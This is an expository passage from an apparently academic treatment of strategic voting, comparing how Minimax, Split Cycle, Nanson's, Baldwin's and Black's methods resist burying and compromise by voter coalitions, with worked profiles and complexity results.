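### Elections that already contain a cycle

A much smaller group can change the result under Minimax when the sincere ballots already contain a cycle. Suppose 35 voters rank the candidates A-B-C, 33 rank them B-C-A and 32 rank them C-A-B. A beats B by 34, B beats C by 36, and C beats A by 30. A wins with the narrowest defeat, but a few voters who rank A last can change that by compromising, and others can then answer them:

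| Change to the ballots | A's worst loss | B's worst loss | C's worst loss | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (sincere ballots) | 30 | 34 | 36 | A |
| 4 B-C-A voters report C-B-A | 30 | 34 | 28 | C |
| 4 A-B-C voters then report B-A-C | 30 | 26 | 28 | B |
| 3 C-A-B voters then report A-C-B | 24 | 26 | 28 | A |

At each step, the voters who change their ballots replace the winner, their last choice, with their second choice. After eleven insincere ballots, A wins again, which gives the voters who rank A last a new reason to change their ballots. Green-Armytage proves that when the true preferences form a cycle, no set of ballots, sincere or insincere, can end this process, because some majority can always replace the winner.

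Each of these ballots shrinks a loss by 2, so a group needs slightly more members than half the gap between the two worst losses. The gaps here are 6, 6 and 4. A winner with a much narrower loss than the others would be safer from small groups, though not from a united majority.

### How hard burying is in practice

Darlington argues that insincere voting poses little danger under Minimax because it works only when there are special circumstances such as a cycle, the manipulators are about as numerous as the margin they want to overturn, and they know quite accurately how everyone else will vote. Range voting, in which voters score each candidate and the highest average wins, is much more vulnerable. Darlington constructs an election in which 1% of voters can overturn a 10-point lead.

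One of Darlington's examples for Minimax, taken from Myers, has 589 voters. B beats both A and C by one vote, and A beats C by 11. If two voters who prefer A-B-C vote A-C-B instead, C beats B by 3. A then has the narrowest defeat, so A wins. Two ballots are enough because B has 195 first places and already 194 last places. Darlington considers the example unrealistic because the two voters would need to predict all three contests almost exactly, and an error could easily elect C, their last choice.

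Another example, which Darlington credits to Hannu Nurmi, has 19 voters and two sincere cycles:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 5 | D-B-C-A |
| 4 | B-C-A-D |
| 3 | A-D-C-B |
| 3 | A-D-B-C |
| 4 | C-A-B-D |

B wins, with a worst loss of 3. If three of the four C-A-B-D voters stay at home, the winner is A, whom they prefer to B. If all four vote but rank only C and A, their favourite, C, wins. Darlington objects that cycles are rare, that the plan needs three or four of the 19 voters, and that a public campaign to explain it to thousands of people would draw ridicule in the newspapers and bring out opposing voters. Two voters are enough, however, which weakens the objection about numbers. If two of the four bury B by reporting C-A-D-B, B loses to D by 7 and C wins.

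The 100-voter election is a harder test for Darlington's argument because it needs no special circumstances. The sincere ballots contain no cycle, A beats C by a wide margin, and the voters' rankings fit a left-right line with A in the middle. A's only weakness is that, like many centrists, it is the first choice of relatively few voters.

B's supporters need to know only that B has more first places than A, which they can learn from a poll of favourites, and that B would comfortably beat C. Suppose B has 42 supporters instead of 48, and A has 41 instead of 35, all of them A-B-C voters. A now beats B by 58 to 42, but if all 42 bury A, B still wins, because its worst loss is by 16 votes and A's is by 18. If B has 41 supporters and A has 42, A wins despite the burying, and the manipulators are no worse off.

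The plan is also easy to explain, since voters rank their favourite first and the main rival last. In Green-Armytage's simulations and survey data, this ballot was enough in more than 90% of the elections where a coalition could manipulate Minimax.

Darlington's point about numbers is more convincing. At least 36 of B's 48 supporters must take part, and a campaign that reaches three-quarters of them is unlikely to stay secret. Once the plan is public, C's supporters have a reason to rank A first, and A's supporters may retaliate by burying B. Either response can defeat the plan, but retaliation elects the candidate whom 83 voters like least.

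In the later version of the manuscript, Darlington concedes that Minimax is not the Condorcet method most resistant to manipulation. In its simulations, a method that elects the Condorcet winner, or the instant-runoff winner if there is none, is far harder to manipulate. Darlington still prefers Minimax because, when simulated voters are sincere, it more often elects the candidate whose positions are closest to theirs. This preference makes sense only if voters would rarely try to bury a rival under either method. Darlington considers that likely, given the risks, but the simulations measure how often burying would work, not how many voters would attempt it.

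## Split Cycle: dropping the weakest defeats and living with ties

Minimax compares candidates' worst losses without considering whether those losses form cycles. Split Cycle discards only the majority wins with the smallest margin in each cycle. Holliday and Pacuit (2021) named the method and first studied it in full in *Split Cycle*. Steve Eppley in 2000 and Jobst Heitzig in 2004 had described close variants on an internet mailing list, as Holliday and Pacuit (2021) acknowledge in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*.

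### Which wins count as defeats

The method has two steps:

1. In every majority cycle, mark the win with the smallest margin, or all the smallest ones if several are equal.
2. After checking every cycle, discard all the marked wins at once.

Each remaining win counts as a defeat, and the undefeated candidates win. A Condorcet winner is in no cycle, because every candidate in a cycle loses to another, so all of that candidate's wins remain and nobody else can win.

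Holliday, Mossé and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Voting and the Splitting of Cycles*, give an example with four candidates and no Condorcet winner:

| Win | Margin | Smallest margin in a cycle? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| D over A | 12 | No | Defeat |
| A over C | 10 | No | Defeat |
| B over C | 8 | No | Defeat |
| C over D | 6 | Yes: D beats A, A beats C, C beats D | Discarded |
| D over B | 4 | Yes: D beats B, B beats C, C beats D | Discarded |

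The contest between A and B is closer than any of these. Whichever of them wins, the win is the smallest in a cycle of all four candidates, so Split Cycle discards it too. The remaining defeats are D over A, A over C, and B over C. Nobody defeats B or D, so they tie.

Split Cycle always leaves at least one candidate undefeated. If every candidate were defeated, some of the defeats would form a cycle, but Split Cycle would have discarded the weakest defeat in that cycle.

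A quicker test works for a single pair. The strength of a chain of wins is its smallest margin, and X defeats Y if X's margin over Y is larger than the strength of every chain from Y back to X. D beats B by only 4, and this win fails the test because B beats C by 8 and C beats D by 6, which forms a chain of strength 6 from B back to D.

### Methods that choose among the undefeated candidates

Several older Condorcet methods always pick from Split Cycle's winners, usually with the same result but sometimes with fewer candidates tied. One of them, Ranked Pairs, goes through the wins from largest to smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with wins already accepted. In the example it accepts D over A, A over C and B over C, rejects C over D, and accepts D over B. D wins because it has no accepted loss.

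The Schulze method, also called Beat Path, compares two candidates by the strongest chain in each direction. The strongest chain from B to D has strength 6 and the strongest from D to B has strength 4, so B defeats D and wins, even though more voters prefer D to B. Holliday and Pacuit consider such a result hard to justify to D's supporters. Split Cycle rules it out by letting one candidate defeat another only if a majority prefers the first to the second.

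Stable Voting, a later method by Holliday and Pacuit, lists the head-to-head contests from largest margin to smallest and elects the first undefeated candidate on the list who would still win if the opponent in that contest withdrew. D's 12-vote win over A comes first, but without A, the other three form a cycle in which B has the narrowest loss, so B would win. B's 8-vote win over C is next, but without C, D beats both remaining candidates. The next eligible contest is D's 4-vote win over B. Without B, D has the narrowest loss in the remaining cycle, so Stable Voting elects D.

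A simpler version of Stable Voting omits the check that the candidate is undefeated. Holliday and colleagues prove that, when no two margins are equal, this version still picks a Split Cycle winner in elections with up to six candidates. They found a counterexample with seven candidates using a program that searches for solutions to logical constraints.

When Split Cycle leaves only one candidate undefeated, Ranked Pairs, Schulze and Stable Voting must all elect that candidate. This always happens in a three-candidate race in which no two margins are equal.

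### Burying under Split Cycle

With three candidates, Split Cycle and Minimax always agree. In a cycle of three, each candidate has one loss, and Split Cycle discards the narrowest, which leaves the candidate who suffered it undefeated. In the 100-voter election from the previous section, B's 48 supporters buried A, the Condorcet winner, and created a cycle in which A's win over B was the smallest. Split Cycle discards that win, so B is the only undefeated candidate. The number of buriers needed, the risk of electing C by mistake and the possible countermoves are also the same as under Minimax.

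A pair-safe Condorcet winner protects these methods, as it does Minimax. Durand proves this for Ranked Pairs and Schulze, and the following argument covers the whole family. Suppose A is pair-safe and a coalition wants to elect D. Whatever its members report, more voters rank A above any given opponent than rank D above A. A's margin over D is therefore larger than the margin of any loss A suffers. Any cycle that contains A's win over D also contains one of these smaller losses, so Split Cycle never discards the win over D. D therefore cannot be among Split Cycle's winners, and so cannot win under Ranked Pairs, Schulze or Stable Voting either.

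With four or more candidates, Split Cycle can resist a plan that works against Minimax. Consider 99 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 17 | A-B-C-D |
| 17 | B-C-A-D |
| 17 | C-A-B-D |
| 48 | D-A-B-C |

A is the Condorcet winner but beats D by only 51 to 48. If 18 of D's supporters bury A by reporting D-B-C-A, C beats A by 52 to 47, which completes a cycle between A, B and C. A's worst loss is now by 5 votes, B's by 29 and C's by 65. D loses to all three by only 3 votes each, so Minimax elects D, whom 51 of the 99 voters rank last.

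Under Split Cycle the plan fails. D beats nobody, so D is in no cycle and all three of D's defeats stand. Split Cycle drops the smallest win in the remaining cycle, which is C's win over A, so A still wins. D's supporters cannot do better with different ballots, because the 51 voters who rank D last are a majority in every contest.

The difference comes from the Smith set, which after the burying consists of A, B and C, since they form a cycle and all beat D. Unlike Minimax, Split Cycle never elects a candidate from outside this set. Every outsider loses to every member of the set, and Split Cycle discards a defeat only if it is in a cycle. These defeats can't be in a cycle, because completing one would require some outsider to beat a member.

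Under Split Cycle, a coalition that wants to replace A with D needs a chain of wins from D back to A, with every margin in the chain at least as large as A's margin over D. Giving A a bad loss is not enough. With three candidates, a successful burying plan creates such a chain anyway, through the candidate the coalition raises above A.

### Why ties remain

Split Cycle seldom leaves many candidates undefeated. Holliday and Pacuit estimated the average number of winners for very large electorates, treating every profile as equally likely. Their estimates were 1.01 with four candidates, 1.08 with seven and 1.16 with ten. Electing the whole Smith set would give averages of 1.44, 2.72 and 4.68.

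In the four-candidate example, one additional voter could not break the tie between B and D with any ballot, but two insincere voters could. If two voters who truly rank the candidates A-C-D-B compromise by reporting A-D-C-B, C's margin over D falls from 6 to 2. C's win over D is then the smallest in the cycle of B, C and D, so D's win over B counts as a defeat. D wins alone, which these voters prefer to a tie between D and B.

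Holliday and Pacuit accept such ties in exchange for a guarantee about new candidates. If X would be among the winners without Y, and a majority prefers X to Y, then under Split Cycle X is still among the winners when Y enters the race. Ranked Pairs, Schulze and Minimax all violate this condition. In simulations with seven candidates and between 9 and 1,001 voters, Schulze violated the condition in more than half the profiles where it left fewer winners than Split Cycle.

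Split Cycle also removes one reason not to vote. Voters who rank X first can never remove X from the winning set by voting, and voters who rank X last can never add X to it. Minimax provides both guarantees, but Ranked Pairs and Schulze provide neither. Neither guarantee prevents burying, in which voters change their ballots rather than abstain.

### What a tie is worth to an insincere voter

If an insincere ballot leads to a tie, the voter's gain depends on how the tie is broken. Holliday and Pacuit leave the choice of tiebreaker open and suggest an even lottery or a runoff between the undefeated candidates.

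In the three-voter profile, voter 1 truly ranks the candidates A-C-B, and C is the Condorcet winner. If voter 1 instead reports A-B-C, the ballots form a cycle in which every margin is one vote, so Split Cycle discards all three wins and A, B and C tie. If voter 1 values A at 1, C at *u* and B at 0, with *u* between 0 and 1, sincere voting yields *u* for certain. Breaking the tie with an even lottery yields (1 + *u*) / 3 on average, which is more than *u* only if *u* is below one half. The misreport therefore helps voter 1 only if C is closer in value to B than to A.

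If voters know in advance how a tiebreaker will choose, they no longer face a gamble, and the method has one of the three problems described for this cycle.

Other ties are worth having however much the voter likes the Condorcet winner. In this profile, A beats both B and C by 3 to 2:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | A-B-C |
| 1 | C-A-B |
| 1 | B-C-A |
| 1 | B-A-C |

If the last voter buries A by reporting B-C-A, C beats A by 3 to 2, B beats C by 4 to 1, and A still beats B by 3 to 2. Split Cycle discards the two one-vote wins, leaving A and B tied. A voter who sincerely ranks B-A-C prefers an even chance of A or B to a certain win for A, whatever value they place on A. A runoff between A and B would remove the gain if the same people voted, because A beats B and nobody benefits from voting insincerely between two candidates.

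When there is a sincere Condorcet winner A, a lone voter who gains by misreporting under Split Cycle always ends up with a tie that includes A. If the number of voters is odd, one changed ballot can at most turn a one-vote win for A into a one-vote loss. If that loss is part of a cycle, Split Cycle discards it, because no margin in the cycle can be smaller. If it is not part of a cycle, A drops out of the Smith set, along with every candidate A still beats. Those include every candidate the voter prefers to A, so the voter gets a worse result. If the number of voters is even, one ballot can at most reduce A's narrowest win to a draw, which leaves A undefeated.

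In the 100-voter election, the result doesn't change if 34 voters bury, but A and B tie if 35 do, and B wins outright if 36 do.

### Comparing sets of winners without a lottery

A voter may not know how likely each tied candidate is to win, so some researchers use cautious rules for comparing sets of winners. Under one of these, Fishburn's extension, a voter prefers a new set to an old one only if they like every added candidate better than everyone who stays and everyone who drops out, and like everyone who stays better than everyone who drops out. One justification is that a fixed ranking, unknown to the voters, will settle the tie.

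By this standard, voter 1 in the three-voter profile gains nothing. The tie adds A, whom voter 1 likes better than C, but also B, whom voter 1 likes less. The B-A-C voter in the five-voter profile does gain, because the only candidate added is their favourite. Split Cycle is therefore manipulable even under this cautious comparison, as is virtually every other common method, according to *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness* (2021). The few exceptions include electing the whole Smith set, also called the top cycle, and electing every candidate whenever there is no Condorcet winner.

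Botan and Endriss (2021), in *Preserving Condorcet Winners under Strategic Manipulation*, ask the narrower question of whether a single voter can gain by misreporting when the sincere ballots have a Condorcet winner. They study tournament solutions, which treat all candidates alike and use only who beats whom, not the margins. They assume an odd number of voters, so no contest can tie, and make only weak assumptions about how voters compare sets of winners. Voters compare single winners according to their rankings, and they cannot prefer one set to another if nothing in their ranking supports it.

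Botan and Endriss's main theorem concerns tournament solutions that pick a single winner in at least one profile without a Condorcet winner. Under every such method, some voter can gain by misreporting when there is a Condorcet winner, however voters compare sets of tied winners. The proof starts from a pattern of pairwise wins in which the method elects X alone although some candidate Y beats X. Botan and Endriss construct an electorate with this pattern in which one voter's ballot, with Y ranked last, decides every contest that Y loses. This voter's true ranking puts X first and Y second. If the voter ranks sincerely, Y beats everyone and wins. If the voter moves Y to last place, the original pattern returns and X wins alone. Neither outcome is a tie, so the voter's attitude to ties doesn't matter.

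Under Copeland's method, which elects the candidate with the most head-to-head wins, a voter can defeat the Condorcet winner by voting insincerely. Three voters rank five candidates C-A-B-D-E, A-C-E-D-B and E-D-B-A-C, and A is the Condorcet winner. If the first voter reports C-B-D-A-E instead, A loses to B and D and keeps only two wins. C, the first voter's favorite, has three and wins alone.

The theorem doesn't cover Split Cycle, which uses margins, and the theorem's conclusion doesn't hold for it either. After the misreport in the Copeland example, every margin is one vote and every win lies in a cycle, so Split Cycle discards all the wins and leaves a five-way tie. More generally, the Condorcet winner remains a winner after any misreport that helps a lone voter, so a voter who never regards a tie as an improvement has no reason to misreport. Split Cycle still meets the theorem's decisiveness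 requirement, because it often picks a single winner from a cycle. The protection against misreporting doesn't extend to groups, as the example of the 36 buriers shows.

Botan and Endriss also identify tournament solutions that protect the Condorcet winner if voters are pessimistic, meaning that they would not give up the Condorcet winner for a tie that includes somebody they like less. Two examples are the Smith set and the Banks set. The Banks set contains every candidate who beats all the others in some cycle-free group that cannot take in another candidate without creating a cycle. Botan and Endriss prove that no tournament solution protects the Condorcet winner if voters are willing to gamble. In the three-voter cycle, a tournament solution must declare a three-way tie because it treats the candidates alike, and voter 1 may prefer that tie to C.

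The Smith set even resists manipulation by groups, because at least one member of any coalition has cause for regret. If a coalition's misreports stop A from being the Condorcet winner, the new Smith set must contain some candidate E who now beats A. E lost to A on the sincere ballots, so at least one member of the coalition ranked E above A while truly preferring A, and that member now faces a tie that includes E.

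In the 100-voter election, B's supporters could not win outright by burying A if the method elected the whole Smith set. If all 48 of them buried A, the result would be a three-way tie that includes C, their last choice. An even lottery would then elect C one time in three, although 83 of the 100 voters rank C last.

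## Nanson's method: when many small losses add up

Minimax and Split Cycle weigh a candidate's losses one at a time. Nanson's method, which the mathematician Edward Nanson published in 1882, adds up all of a candidate's head-to-head results to get a Borda score. Officials remove everyone whose score is below the average, count the ballots again as if only the remaining candidates had stood, and repeat until one candidate is left. Baldwin's method, a variant from 1926, removes only the candidate with the lowest score in each round. Narodytska, Walsh and Xia (2011), in *Manipulation of Nanson's and Baldwin's Rules*, list the universities of Melbourne and Adelaide and the State of Michigan among the places that have used the two methods.

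Nanson's method also has a strict and a weak version. The strict version removes only candidates below the average score. The weak version, which Durand identifies as the original, also removes those exactly at the average. If all the remaining candidates have the same score, either version needs a tie-break.

### Why a Condorcet winner survives every round

A candidate's Borda score is the total number of votes they receive in all their head-to-head contests, because each Borda point is one vote against one rival. With *n* voters and *k* remaining candidates, the average score is *n*(*k* − 1)/2, which is half the votes in each of *k* − 1 contests. A Condorcet winner gets more than half the votes in every contest, so their score is above the average in every round and neither version of Nanson's method can remove them. Baldwin's method cannot remove them either, because it removes the candidate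 with the lowest score, which is never above the average.

For the same reason, a candidate who loses to every other candidate has a below-average score and cannot win. So the strategy that worked under Minimax in the previous section's 99-voter election fails here. D's 48 supporters can give D at most 144 points, and the other 51 voters rank D last and give D none. The average is 148.5, so D is eliminated in the first round.

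### Three candidates

In a three-candidate race, a candidate's Borda score minus the average equals their first places minus their last places. Nanson's method therefore removes the Condorcet winner A when more ballots put A last than first, which is also when burying A succeeds under Minimax. In the 100-voter election, where A had 35 first places, B's supporters again need 36 buriers under the strict version of the method. If exactly 35 of them bury A, A's score equals the average of 100, so the strict version keeps A, who then beats B by 52 to 48, while the weak version removes A and elects B.

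In a cycle of three with unequal margins, Nanson's method always agrees with Minimax. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, with C's win over A the narrowest. A's Borda score is above average because A wins by more than it loses by. C loses by more than it wins by, so its score is below average and it is eliminated. A, the Minimax winner, then wins either at once or by beating B.

Baldwin's method can give a different result. Suppose 41 voters rank the candidates A-B-C, 39 rank them C-A-B and 20 rank them B-C-A. The Borda scores are 121 for A, 98 for C and 81 for B, and A has the narrowest pairwise loss. Nanson's method removes B and C together and elects A. Baldwin's method removes only B, and C then beats A by 59 to 41.

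This difference makes burying harder to organise under Baldwin's method. If all 48 of B's supporters in the 100-voter election report B-C-A, the scores are 131 for B, 87 for A and 82 for C. Baldwin's method removes C, and A then beats B. To get C above A, at least six of the 48 have to report C-B-A instead. With six, C has 88 points, so A is removed first and B beats C by 77 to 23.

### Six buriers among 19 voters

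With four candidates, Nanson's method can fail where Minimax and Split Cycle are safe. This is the 19-voter profile in which A was a pair-safe Condorcet winner:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | A-B-C-D |
| 6 | B-A-C-D |
| 5 | C-A-B-D |
| 6 | D-A-B-C |

A beats B and D by 13 to 6 and C by 14 to 5. The sincere Borda scores are 40 for A, 33 for B, 23 for C and 18 for D. Now suppose B's six supporters bury A by reporting B-C-D-A. Each row of the next table gives the votes that a candidate receives against each rival:

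| | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs D | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 13 | 8 | 7 | 28 |
| B | 6 | – | 14 | 13 | 33 |
| C | 11 | 5 | – | 13 | 29 |
| D | 12 | 6 | 6 | – | 24 |

The average is 28.5, so Nanson's method removes A and D. B then beats C by 14 to 5 and wins, although 13 of the 19 voters prefer A to B.

Minimax still elects A on these ballots, because A's worst loss is by 5 votes, to D, and every other candidate has a loss of at least 7. Split Cycle also elects A alone. C's and D's wins over A are each the smallest win in a cycle through B, so Split Cycle discards both, and A's win over B stands. Nanson's method adds A's losses to C (by 3) and D (by 5), and the total of 8 is more than A's 7-vote win over B.

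Kemeny–Young adds up losses in a similar way, and the same plan works against it. The ranking A-B-C-D contradicts the majorities for C over A (margin 3) and D over A (margin 5), while B-C-D-A contradicts only the majority for A over B (margin 7). B-C-D-A therefore has 45 disagreements with the ballots and A-B-C-D has 46, so B wins.

All six of B's supporters must take part. If one votes sincerely, A has 30 points and survives the first round, C and D are eliminated, and A beats B as before. The six can rank C and D in either order, as long as they put B first and A last, and B will still beat both. A failed attempt leaves them no worse off here, whereas under Minimax the same kind of ballot can elect the buriers' last choice.

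Baldwin's method elects A on the same ballots. It removes D, then C, and A beats B by 13 to 6. B's supporters could not put A alone in last place by voting differently either. The 13 other voters give A 28 of the 114 points, which leaves at most 86 for the other three candidates, so at least one of them has 28 or fewer. If A survives the first round, A is above the average in any later round that includes B.

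The six could still aim for a tie. If two report B-C-D-A, two B-D-C-A, one C-D-B-A and one D-C-B-A, then A and C tie for last place with 28 points. If the tie-break removes A, B wins. If it removes C, B comes last in the next round, and D, whom B's supporters like least, beats A in the final.

### The set-safe condition

A pair-safe Condorcet winner is safe under Minimax because no single loss can become bad enough to change the result. Safety under Nanson's method requires a stronger condition that limits all the losses together. Durand calls a candidate who meets this condition a set-safe Condorcet winner.

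Suppose A is the Condorcet winner and a coalition wants to elect X. At some point, the method must remove A while X is still in the race. Let the remaining opponents of A in that round be a group of *t* candidates, one of whom is X. As under Minimax, A's votes against an opponent Y include at least those of everyone who prefers A to both X and Y, because these voters are outside the coalition. Adding these up gives the lowest Borda score to which the coalition can reduce A, and the average in that round is *tn*/2. So A is set-safe if, for every rival X and every group of *t* opponents that includes X,

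(sum over each opponent Y in the group of the voters who prefer A to both X and Y) > *tn*/2.

When Y is X, the term is the number of voters who prefer A to X. If the condition holds, A's score is above the average in every round that includes X, whatever the coalition reports. Neither version of Nanson's method removes A in those rounds, and Baldwin's method does not either, because A is never last. X therefore cannot win. The same is true of every rival, so both methods are immune to coalitional manipulation when there is a set-safe winner.

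There is a quicker test than checking every group. For each rival X, the excess is the number of votes by which A's support against X exceeds half the electorate. For each other opponent Y, the shortfall is the number of votes by which the voters who prefer A to both X and Y fall short of half, or zero if they make up at least half. A is set-safe if, for every X, the excess is larger than the sum of the shortfalls.

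In the 19-voter profile, half the electorate is 9.5. A has 13 votes against B, an excess of 3.5. Eight voters prefer A to both B and C, and seven prefer A to both B and D, so the shortfalls are 1.5 and 2.5. They add up to 4, which is half a vote more than the excess, so A misses the condition. A fell below the average by the same amount after the burying.

A set-safe winner is always pair-safe. For a group of two opponents, X and Y, the set-safe condition requires that the number of voters who prefer A to X, plus the number who prefer A to both, exceed *n*. Subtracting the number who prefer A to X from both sides gives the pair-safe condition. With three candidates, no group has more than two opponents, so the two conditions are the same.

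Manipulation also fails under Kemeny–Young when the sincere winner, A, is set-safe. Even after a manipulation, a ranking with X at the top and A further down could not win, because moving A to the top would always reduce the number of disagreements.

Like pair-safety, the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Durand shows that Nanson's and Baldwin's methods are both immune in the 11-voter profile from the section on Minimax, although nobody there is even pair-safe.

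### How hard it is to find the right ballot

Simple arithmetic is enough to find an insincere ballot that works when there are three or four candidates, but the search can become very long when there are dozens. Some researchers have hoped that this difficulty would protect elections. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, by Conitzer and Walsh, traces the idea to *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, by Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989). In the basic version of the problem, one voter knows every other ballot and asks whether some ballot of their own would elect a particular candidate. The voter can find the best result they can achieve by asking this about each candidate.

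Bartholdi and colleagues show that a simple procedure often answers the question:

1. Put the chosen candidate first.
2. In the next place, put any remaining candidate who can go there without stopping the chosen candidate from winning.
3. Repeat until the ballot is full. If no remaining candidate fits, no ballot can succeed.

In the five-voter profile from the section on Split Cycle, A is the Condorcet winner and the last voter ranks the candidates B-A-C. To elect B, this voter puts B first and tries A second, but then A wins. Putting C second makes A and B tie, which counts as success here, so the ballot B-C-A works.

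The procedure works when the candidate with the highest score wins and a ballot affects a candidate's score only through which candidates it ranks below them. Ranking additional candidates below them must also never lower their score. Plurality, Borda, Minimax and Copeland all meet these conditions. With *q* candidates, the voter needs at most about *q*² trials.

Elimination methods do not meet these conditions, because a candidate's survival in one round depends on which candidates were eliminated earlier. Those eliminations depend on the whole ballot, so the manipulator cannot fill one place without considering the rest.

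Researchers show that a problem of this kind is hard by comparing it with problems already known to be hard. NP is the class of problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, and the hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. A fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for all of them, but nobody has found one. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as these. To prove that a manipulation problem is NP-hard, researchers usually convert every instance of a known NP-complete problem into an election that can be manipulated exactly when the original problem has a solution.

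For Baldwin's method, Narodytska and colleagues start from the exact cover problem. Given a collection of items and a list of sets of three items each, the problem is to decide whether some of the sets together contain every item exactly once. In the corresponding election, each item and each set is a candidate, and the manipulator chooses which set candidates to put at the bottom of the ballot. When one of these leaves the race, the three items in that set lose points and leave in the next three rounds. The manipulator's favourite survives only if all the items leave in this way, which requires an exact cover. A related construction works for Nanson's method. Under both methods, deciding whether a single manipulator can make their favourite win is NP-complete.

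Groups also face the difficulty that their members may have to cast different ballots. Xia, Conitzer and colleagues, in *Complexity of unweighted coalitional manipulation under some common voting rules*, prove that coalitional manipulation of Minimax is NP-complete for any fixed number of manipulators of two or more. In the hard elections they construct, the coalition has to give every rival a bad loss by arranging some of them in a loop, and its members must start the loop at different places on their ballots. Finding the loop amounts to finding two routes through a network that never meet. Under Ranked Pairs, the problem is NP-complete even for one manipulator. In the version published in 2009, Xia, Zuckerman and colleagues add that even approximating the smallest successful coalition is extremely hard under Ranked Pairs.

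| Method | Smallest number of manipulators for which these proofs show hardness |
|---|---|
| Borda | 2 |
| Minimax | 2 |
| Ranked Pairs | 1 |
| Nanson | 1 |
| Baldwin | 1 |

The result for Borda comes from *Complexity of and Algorithms for the Manipulation of Borda, Nanson's and Baldwin's* (Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2014). Copeland's method is easy for one voter to manipulate, but this also becomes NP-complete when ties are broken in favour of the candidate whose beaten opponents have the highest total of Copeland scores. Bartholdi and colleagues studied this tie-break because chess federations used it or close variants of it.

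### Why this protects little when there are few candidates

All the results in the table assume that the number of candidates can grow without limit. The exact-cover construction for Baldwin's method uses one candidate for every item and every set, plus three more, so a puzzle with 30 items and 40 sets becomes an election with 73 candidates. In a race with four candidates, a lone manipulator can try all 24 possible ballots.

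Coalitions have more possibilities, but a computer can still check them when there are few candidates and every vote counts the same, because only the number of members who cast each ballot matters. Six voters can divide themselves among the 24 rankings of four candidates in 475,020 ways, and 48 voters among the six rankings of three candidates in 2,869,685 ways. For a fixed number of candidates, the number of ways grows only polynomially with the coalition's size.

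Manipulation can be computationally hard even with very few candidates if votes have different weights, as they do at a shareholders' meeting. Davies and colleagues prove that coalitional manipulation is then NP-hard for Baldwin's method with three or more candidates and for Nanson's with four or more. With three candidates, the problem remains easy for Nanson's method because the whole coalition can cast the same ballot. If it wants P to win against A and B, it need only try P-A-B and P-B-A.

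Baldwin's method may require the coalition to split its votes, as in the 100-voter election. In the hard example that Davies and colleagues construct, B would beat P in a final, so the coalition must get B removed first. A and P both outscore B only if the coalition divides its total weight equally between P-A-B and A-P-B. Deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums is NP-complete. If all votes count the same, any coalition with an even number of members can split in half, so this difficulty disappears.

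NP-hardness also describes only the worst cases, and a coalition does not need the best possible plan. *Algorithms for the coalitional manipulation problem* (Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2009) gives fast algorithms for coalitions under Borda and Minimax, and analyses how large their errors can be. The Borda algorithm builds one ballot at a time, ranking the coalition's chosen candidate first and the others from lowest to highest current score. It uses at most one more manipulator than necessary.

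Baldwin's method has no such guarantee. Narodytska and colleagues construct elections with seven candidates and 42*m* voters, for any even number *m*, in which the same procedure uses at least *m* more manipulators than necessary.

They also test five such shortcuts on 3,000 small elections with five candidates and five sincere voters, to which they add manipulators. These elections are small enough for a computer to find the smallest successful coalition by trying everything. With randomly drawn rankings, the best shortcut found a coalition of that size in 99.8% of elections under Borda, 78.0% under Nanson and 75.8% under Baldwin. A shortcut that misses the smallest coalition still finds a larger one, so these results don't fully support Narodytska and colleagues' conclusion that both elimination methods are difficult to manipulate in practice. In elections with 128 candidates and 128 sincere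 voters, also drawn at random, the best shortcut needed about 12 manipulators on average under either method. When they drew the rankings from a model in which voters tend to copy one another, it needed more than 80.

Current software can usually determine whether a coalition could manipulate a real election with up to eleven candidates. Durand ran a program to do this on two collections of real preferences. Among profiles with at least five candidates, it left at most about 4% undecided for Nanson, Baldwin, Minimax, Ranked Pairs or Kemeny–Young, even though finding the sincere winner is NP-hard under Kemeny–Young. Neural networks can also learn to manipulate Nanson's method, and a single simple ballot often suffices on real data (see later sections).

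The structure of voters' sincere preferences can also make manipulation easier to compute. Davies and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Felix Brandt and others that many manipulation problems have fast algorithms under any Condorcet method when the votes are single-peaked.

Missing information is a more realistic obstacle than computing time. All the hardness results above assume that the manipulators know every other ballot exactly. Davies and colleagues note that if manipulators have only a probability distribution over the other ballots, manipulating Nanson's or Baldwin's method is NP-hard even with few candidates and equally weighted votes. This is also a worst-case result. In the 19-voter profile, B's six supporters would need no calculation, but they would have to know that A is the rival to beat and persuade one another to rank A last.

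## The same majority test with different fallbacks: Borda and instant runoff

Nanson's method elects the Condorcet winner, if there is one, without checking for one. Other methods start with a majority test. A candidate who beats every other candidate head-to-head wins, and a second method decides only if nobody does. Black's method, which Duncan Black proposed in 1958, falls back on the Borda score, while Condorcet–instant-runoff falls back on an instant runoff. How well each method protects a sincere Condorcet winner depends on how its fallback counts the buriers' ballots.

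### Black's method

A profile from Durand has 100 voters and five candidates:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40 | A-B-C-D-E |
| 36 | B-A-C-D-E |
| 12 | C-D-A-B-E |
| 12 | C-E-A-B-D |

A beats B by 64 to 36, C by 76 to 24, and D and E by 88 to 12 each. A also has the highest Borda score, 316 against 288 for B. Now suppose B's 36 supporters bury A by reporting B-C-D-E-A. Each row gives a candidate's votes against each rival:

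| | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs D | vs E | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 64 | 40 | 52 | 52 | 208 |
| B | 36 | – | 76 | 88 | 88 | 288 |
| C | 60 | 24 | – | 100 | 100 | 284 |
| D | 48 | 12 | 0 | – | 88 | 148 |
| E | 48 | 12 | 0 | 12 | – | 72 |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so there is no Condorcet winner. Black's method elects B, although 64 voters prefer A to B.

The same ballots elect A under Minimax, because A's only loss is by 20 votes, while B loses to A by 28 and C loses to B by 52. Nanson's method also elects A. It first removes D and E, who score below the average of 200. Among the remaining three, B has 112 points, A 104 and C 84, so C is removed next, and A beats B by 64 to 36. B has more points than A in both rounds, but Nanson's method uses points only to decide who is removed, and the last two candidates meet head-to-head. Under Black's method the points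 decide the winner, so B wins, because A's 28-point lead over B in their head-to-head contest is smaller than the 108 points by which A trails B against the other three.

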